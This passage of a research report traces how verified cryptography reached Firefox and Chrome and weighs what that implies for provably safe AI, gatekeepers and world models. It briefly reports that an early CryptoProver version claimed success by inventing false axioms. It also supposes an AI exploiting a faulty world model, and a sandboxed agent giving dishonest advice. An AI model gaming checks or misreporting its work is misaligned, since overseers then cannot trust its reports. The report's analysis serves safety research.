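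Engineers and researchers also had to meet. The High Assurance Crypto Software workshop (HACS) first took place in 2016. *Notes on HACS 2017* (Taubert, 2017) describes the second workshop, in January 2017, with 70 to 80 people. Maintainers of NSS, BoringSSL and OpenSSL spent two days with developers of HACL*, F* and Coq projects. Chris Hawblitzel of the Vale team gave Taubert, who worked on NSS at Mozilla, a 45-minute lesson on Z3. On an optional third day, some participants worked on putting generated code into existing libraries. Eight months later, HACL* code was in Firefox's test version.

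The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the workshop caused the adoption. Barthe, Bhargavan and colleagues (2022) claim in *HACS 2023 Overview* that HACS "catalyzed significant advances", but they organised it and were seeking participants for the next one. HACS's *Projects & Links* lists both HACL* and Fiat-Crypto and says that some of the listed projects grew out of the workshop, but does not name them. Fiat-Crypto cannot be one of these, because its repository is older than the first workshop. HACS is more likely to have sped up the adoption of tools than their development.

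Very few people had to agree before verified code could ship. In October 2015, Google reported that BoringSSL was used in Chromium on nearly all platforms, in the new version of Android and on Google's own servers. Before BoringSSL, a change could require several days of moving patches between repositories. By 2017, a handful of BoringSSL maintainers could put a new multiplication routine into all these products by accepting one change. Mozilla's engineers had similar control over Firefox. Barbosa and colleagues add that it helped when researchers worked or interned at the companies, and that the HACL* team was willing to do packaging and testing that many academic projects avoid.

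Maintainers may have adopted the code for reasons other than its proofs. In the talk *Fiat Cryptography*, Chlipala (2022), one of the system's developers, gives three reasons for adopting Fiat-Crypto. The first is "general paranoia" about bugs. But HACL* offered similar protection, and Chlipala found that practitioners cared little that Fiat-Crypto required them to trust less code. The second is that libraries often lacked good code for some combination of curve and processor, and a generator could supply it. The third is speed, as when BoringSSL replaced its X25519 assembly with generated C.

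Chlipala leaves open whether formal methods made a big difference. The proofs may have let a small group build a reliable compiler quickly, or Google may simply have wanted a new kind of compiler that students happened to have verified. Either way, the code would probably have taken longer to find users if the proofs had been its only advantage.

### CompCert and seL4

The CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel had major proofs by 2009 but took longer to gain users. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at INRIA verified CompCert in the proof assistant Coq. Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney used another proof assistant, Isabelle, to prove that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet the kernel's specification.

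| System | Main proof | Effort | First notable use | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* X25519 | 2017 | person-months | Firefox, 2017 | 64-bit Firefox |
| CompCert | 2006–2009 | a few person-years | commercial sales from 2015 | mainly safety-critical embedded software |
| seL4 | 2009 | about 20 person-years, including tools | experimental aircraft, mid-2010s | mainly defence and other embedded systems |

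MIT News' *Automated cryptocode generator is helping secure the web* reports the researchers' estimate that about 90% of Chrome's secure communications used Fiat-Crypto code. Chlipala later put the share for all browsers at "probably over 95%". Both figures measure the share of connections that use a few verified routines, which are much smaller than a verified kernel or compiler.

The difference in effort explains only part of the difference in use, because CompCert and seL4 still had to find users after their proofs were complete. A browser maker can replace one function and leave its callers almost unchanged. To adopt seL4, a manufacturer has to build its software around a different kernel. CompCert is easier to try, but it compiles a whole program, so any loss of speed affects all of it. That loss ruled it out for HACL*. Researchers later extended CompCert to preserve secret independence,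 but Barbosa and colleagues report that its output was still slower than that of GCC and Clang.

### Projects that never reached a browser

This report studies Firefox and Chrome because they shipped verified code, which biases the result. miTLS, a verified TLS implementation from 2013, had still not replaced either browser's protocol code 13 years later, so its interval has no end date and is not in the table. Averaging only completed intervals leaves out all such projects and makes the path look shorter and more certain than it was.

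The same bias affects the list of causes. A short specification or a willing maintainer may look decisive only because nobody has counted the failed projects that had the same advantage. The comparisons with miTLS and the 2016 library help, but they are few, and the projects in each pair differ in several ways. Firefox and Chrome are also not independent successes, because their developers attended the same workshops, knew about the same bugs and began with the same curve.

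One success with verified code did not guarantee another. In 2019 Swamy predicted that unverified cryptography would be "a liability" within five years. In 2024 Chrome introduced ML-KEM with code whose description mentions no proof, even though its developers had worked with Fiat-Crypto for seven years.

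## What the record implies for verified guarantees about AI systems

Some AI researchers want advanced AI systems to come with machine-checked proofs of safety. Browser cryptography is one of the few fields in which machine-checked proofs already cover software in everyday use, and some people have worked in both fields. Jason Gross co-wrote Fiat-Crypto and later helped prove bounds on the accuracy of small neural networks. Haoze Wu co-wrote both CryptoProver and the latest report on the main competition for neural-network verifiers. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann lists cryptographic libraries among the things a British research programme on safe AI might verify. None of these authors made the point-by-point comparison with X25519 or the timing calculations below.

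### What a guarantee would say

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, so that it provably satisfies requirements people have written down. They argue that no other path guarantees control over AGI. They also write that even an AI that people cannot understand could be required to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends.

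David Dalrymple and colleagues define the idea more generally in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their definition has three components: a world model, which describes how the AI's surroundings behave; a safety specification, which states what must not happen; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee. In one form, the guarantee is an upper bound on a probability,

Pr[the system violates S, according to W] ≤ ε,

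where W is the world model, S is the specification and ε is small.

A water tank makes a simple example. Suppose the tank must always hold between 10 and 100 litres, and users draw between 0 and 2 litres a minute. Every minute, an AI system looks at the level x and proposes to add u litres. A small program accepts the proposal only if

x + u − 2 ≥ 10 and x + u ≤ 100.

Otherwise, it tops the tank up to 12 litres if the level is below that, and adds nothing if not. Whatever the AI proposes, a level that starts in the permitted range is still in it a minute later, so by induction it stays there forever. The proof does not depend on how the AI works. Ammann calls such a checking program a gatekeeper.

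The proof depends on the 2-litre figure. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres a minute, the level can fall below 10 even though every step of the proof is valid. The 2-litre figure is the world model, and no proof checker can verify it.

People usually call an AI system aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. A verified guarantee of alignment would therefore need a specification of those intentions and a world model covering everything the system might affect, and nobody has written either.

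### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Researchers can also try to prove properties of the neural network inside an AI system. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the usual problem as showing that no input in a given set leads to an output defined as unsafe. The input set is often a small neighbourhood of one example, such as all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in every pixel.

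The leading tools combine bounds on intermediate values, much like the interval analysis in Fiat-Crypto, with splitting into cases. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x),

and the output a + b. The claim is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so interval analysis allows an output of up to 2 and cannot prove the claim. The tool then splits the inputs at 0. If x is positive, b is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and the output is again at most 1. Both cases are safe, so the claim holds.

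A network with thousands of such neurons can need an enormous number of cases. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means they should never accept a false claim but may fail to prove a true one.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report what current tools can do. The table shows some of the networks the organisers used.

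| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | same class for a whole range of encoded sentences |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | ten rules about turning advice |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same class if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | same class if chosen pixels change, from one pixel to all of them |

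The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. This success rate is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because nearly a third of the problems concerned the 4,000-parameter sentence filters. The vision transformers have the same basic design as today's language models, but only two or three layers. Their designers kept them small because transformers are so hard to verify.

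Accuracy also suffers. One contributor trained image classifiers to make proofs easier. The best two classified 83.54% and 85.37% of small photographs correctly, while ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the same photographs correctly. For the narrower of the two networks, α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.04% of the photographs keep their correct class when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, it could prove this for 35.49%.

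The results deserve less trust than a Coq proof. When a verifier reports that a property is proved, it does not yet have to supply a proof that a small, separate program can check, although the organisers want to require this eventually. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks compute with rounded numbers.

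A further problem with language models, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, is that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 pieces, so a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers cannot check them all. X25519 also has too many inputs to test individually, with 2^251 possible secrets for every point, but a proof covers them all because the function obeys simple algebraic laws. A proof about a language model would need something comparable, which nobody has found for unrestricted text.

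Partial results exist for older models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Attention determines how much each earlier word influences the next calculation. The test of one of the first two layers covered 480 queries, one for each combination of 5 sample texts, 8 positions in each text and 12 parts of the layer. The bounds hold only close to those samples and do not constrain what the model writes.

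### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross and others tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task. Their method requires a program that takes the network's parameters and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A wrong explanation can weaken the bound or lengthen the calculation, but the bound remains true.

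*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies networks whose task is to find the largest of K numbers. If K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, a brute-force proof has to check all 64^4, or about 16.8 million, sequences. If a network works by attending most to the largest number and then copying it, a proof can check separately how much attention each number gets and whether the network copies it correctly, which takes far fewer steps.

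Better understanding produced shorter proofs, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. But the networks had a single layer and lacked components that ordinary language models have. Even in these networks, the researchers could do little to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

The main obstacle was what the researchers call compounding structureless errors. A trained network follows the explanation only approximately, and its deviations have no pattern that a proof could use. If a calculation contains 100 independent deviations of 0.01, each up or down at random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 1. With more layers, the allowance soon exceeds the quantity the proof is about. Programmers could tighten such allowances in Fiat-Crypto by substituting an equivalent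 formula, but no such formula exists for random deviations.

Tegmark describes a way around this in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add and generated a Python program that does the same. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly. The proof does not cover the network, so users would have to run the program instead. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The approach suits tasks that people can specify exactly, and for many of those they could also write a verified program without training a network first.

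### Five comparisons with X25519

The F* specification of X25519 is only 73 lines, and anyone can run it on official test vectors. Even a modest property of language is much harder to specify, as the sentence filter from the competition shows. One version should recognise when a person asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. Its developers took such questions from a dataset, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to encode each variant as a point with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box around these points, and verifiers had to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A new way of asking may fall outside the box, so a valid proof does not show that the filter recognises every form of the question. For larger systems, researchers are still designing languages for writing specifications. ARIA, the agency behind the British programme,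 lists 22 projects on the underlying theory.

Bernstein chose a simple curve, and the HACL* team wrote its code so that F* could verify it. Training, by contrast, sets a network's parameters to improve its performance. Developers can train for provability too, but the image classifiers above performed worse as a result. A gatekeeper avoids this problem because the proof covers a small program that people designed.

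Verified cryptography also needs a kind of world model, which is its description of the processor. Although manufacturers document their processors in detail, this description can still be wrong about details such as how long a multiplication takes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a much broader world model that covers all future effects of the system that matter to the specification. For an AI that gives advice or writes software, those effects include what people do with the results.

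The function X25519 has stayed the same since 2006. When programmers change the code that implements it, they lose the guarantee until they recheck the code, as Bhargavan stresses, but the old theorem still states the right goal. AI companies replace their models much more often. In November 2025, Dalrymple spoke of four or five new frontier models in a year. Retraining changes a model's parameters, which voids any proof about them and possibly the explanation behind the proof. A verifier can recheck a small network automatically, with a limit of about two minutes per property for ACAS Xu. The tank's gatekeeper needs a new proof when someone replaces the pump, but not when a new AI arrives.

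Most of the known faults around verified cryptography were in unverified wrappers, and developers could send users a corrected version. Some of the harm may be permanent, since nobody can take back a stolen key, but people keep control of the software. If a faulty guarantee persuaded them to give an AGI wide powers, they might not get the chance to correct the mistake. An AI rewarded for results could also settle on actions that a faulty world model counts as safe, much as an early version of CryptoProver reported success by inventing false axioms.

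### The dispute about world models

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that guarantees about the physical world are out of reach. No set of symbolic rules comes close to fully describing physics, chemistry or biology. Even with complete rules, Dickson writes, software could hardly get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. He is puzzled that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have known for decades.

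Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Some proposals would require a formal model of how molecules affect the human body. Scientists do not know what much of human RNA does, and the model would also need quantum chemistry, so Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for such a model to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

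In an older objection, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". This seems a lesser worry, because engineers still build sound bridges with Newton's mechanics, and failures result much more often from ignorance about particular cells or pipes than from a wrong law of nature.

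In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. He concedes that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of difficulty, but says the next decade will bring much more powerful adversaries and AI systems with much greater mathematical ability. In another comment, he notes that engineers can already verify software, operating systems and chips. He wants makers of self-driving cars to supply machine-checkable certificates covering each level from the hardware up to the effects on society.

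*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers more directly that a world model does not have to be complete. Where people are unsure, the model can allow for more than is likely to happen. In the tank example, engineers could assume that users and leaks together take up to 5 litres a minute. The gatekeeper would then keep at least 15 litres in the tank before each minute's use, and the guarantee would still hold if a pipe burst on the scale described above.

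Every possibility added through such caution rules out some actions. For a tank, this means keeping 3 litres of extra reserve. For a new drug whose effects nobody can bound, a sufficiently cautious model would have to include the possibility of serious harm, and the gatekeeper would forbid the drug. The answer therefore works where engineers can put limits on what they don't know, as they often can for tanks, power grids and computer networks. It does little for an AI that acts freely in society, where Dickson's objection still holds.

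Writing proofs faster with AI does not change this much. Once people had supplied the contracts, CryptoProver needed only hours for a proof that had taken three people months, and AI now writes verification tools as well. Over two months, two researchers had the AI programming tool Claude Code write Vibecheck, a verifier that came second in the neural-network competition. But AI saves the most labour in writing proofs and programs, and a checker can reject a bad proof. Ammann writes that as proofs grow, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check. AI can help draft a world model too, but someone has to compare it with the world. Hax's developers can test their model of Rust's library against the real library, which nobody can do with a model of society.

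Both sides agree that verified software around AI systems is worth having. Programmers can use much the same methods to verify a firewall, an operating-system kernel or an AI agent's sandbox as they used for X25519. Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours such work but says it is no substitute for research on AI safety. An agent that a bug-free sandbox keeps away from forbidden files can still give its users dishonest advice.

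### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas covered in this report is a programme run by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

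The programme has since given up part of that plan. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine-learning side. He said AI companies were advancing faster than he had expected and would probably soon provide most of the necessary capabilities. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have been good enough. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models.

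ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, such as energy networks, but let the existing ones finish. It did so partly because the original plan had assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and this had turned out to be wrong. A gatekeeper can't protect people from an AI that someone else runs without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

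The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on Android devices. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, each team that builds verified software can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and a team that attacks that software can receive £2 million to £3 million. ARIA opened another call in September 2026, for work in eight-week cycles. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

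ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, so in changing course it has not conceded that guarantees about AI are impossible. But with limited time, the programme's leaders chose to verify software whose purpose people can write down precisely, the kind for which verification had already worked in browsers.

### What the dates can and cannot predict

Whether proofs about AI will come too late depends on which forecast of AI one believes and which interval from the history of verified cryptography one uses to estimate the delay. By some measures, verified cryptography took decades to reach browsers, which might suggest that proofs about AI will come too late.

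Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ widely. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, showed October 2032 as the expected date of the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert estimate of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The two questions define general AI differently, and the institute's definition is demanding.

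The next table adds each of three intervals from the history of browser cryptography to September 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro published their proposal.

| Interval | Resulting date | Before October 2032? | Before 2050? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat-Crypto's repository to Chrome, 28 months | January 2026 | yes | yes |
| Halevi's call for tools to Firefox, 149 months | February 2036 | no | yes |
| Provable security to Firefox, 35 years | 2058 | no | no |

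The shortest interval has already passed without producing a guaranteed safe AI, and the longest would miss both forecasts. The starting date is also arbitrary. Counting from 2017, when researchers showed that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, would move every date about six years earlier.

A single case can't show how much such intervals vary, and this one ended in success, whereas alignment may never be proved. The causes of delay also differ. Cryptographers had a clear specification and were waiting for tools and adopters. Tools for proofs about AI are improving quickly, but there is no specification of alignment to prove a system against.

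Both dates in such a calculation also depend on progress in AI. Faster progress brings the deadline closer and makes proofs easier to produce, so we cannot simply assume that the pace of work from 2005 will hold in 2030. Easier proofs help most where a specification already exists.

The forecasts still matter for planning research. If general AI arrives in 2032, about six years remain. Judging by how long HACL* and EverCrypt took, that is enough time to verify much of the software that contains and connects AI systems, but it would be risky to rely on also having a specification of alignment by then. If general AI arrives in 2050, slower work on specifications and world models has time to produce results. Dalrymple gave the shorter timelines as a reason for ARIA's move to information technology, where results come sooner.
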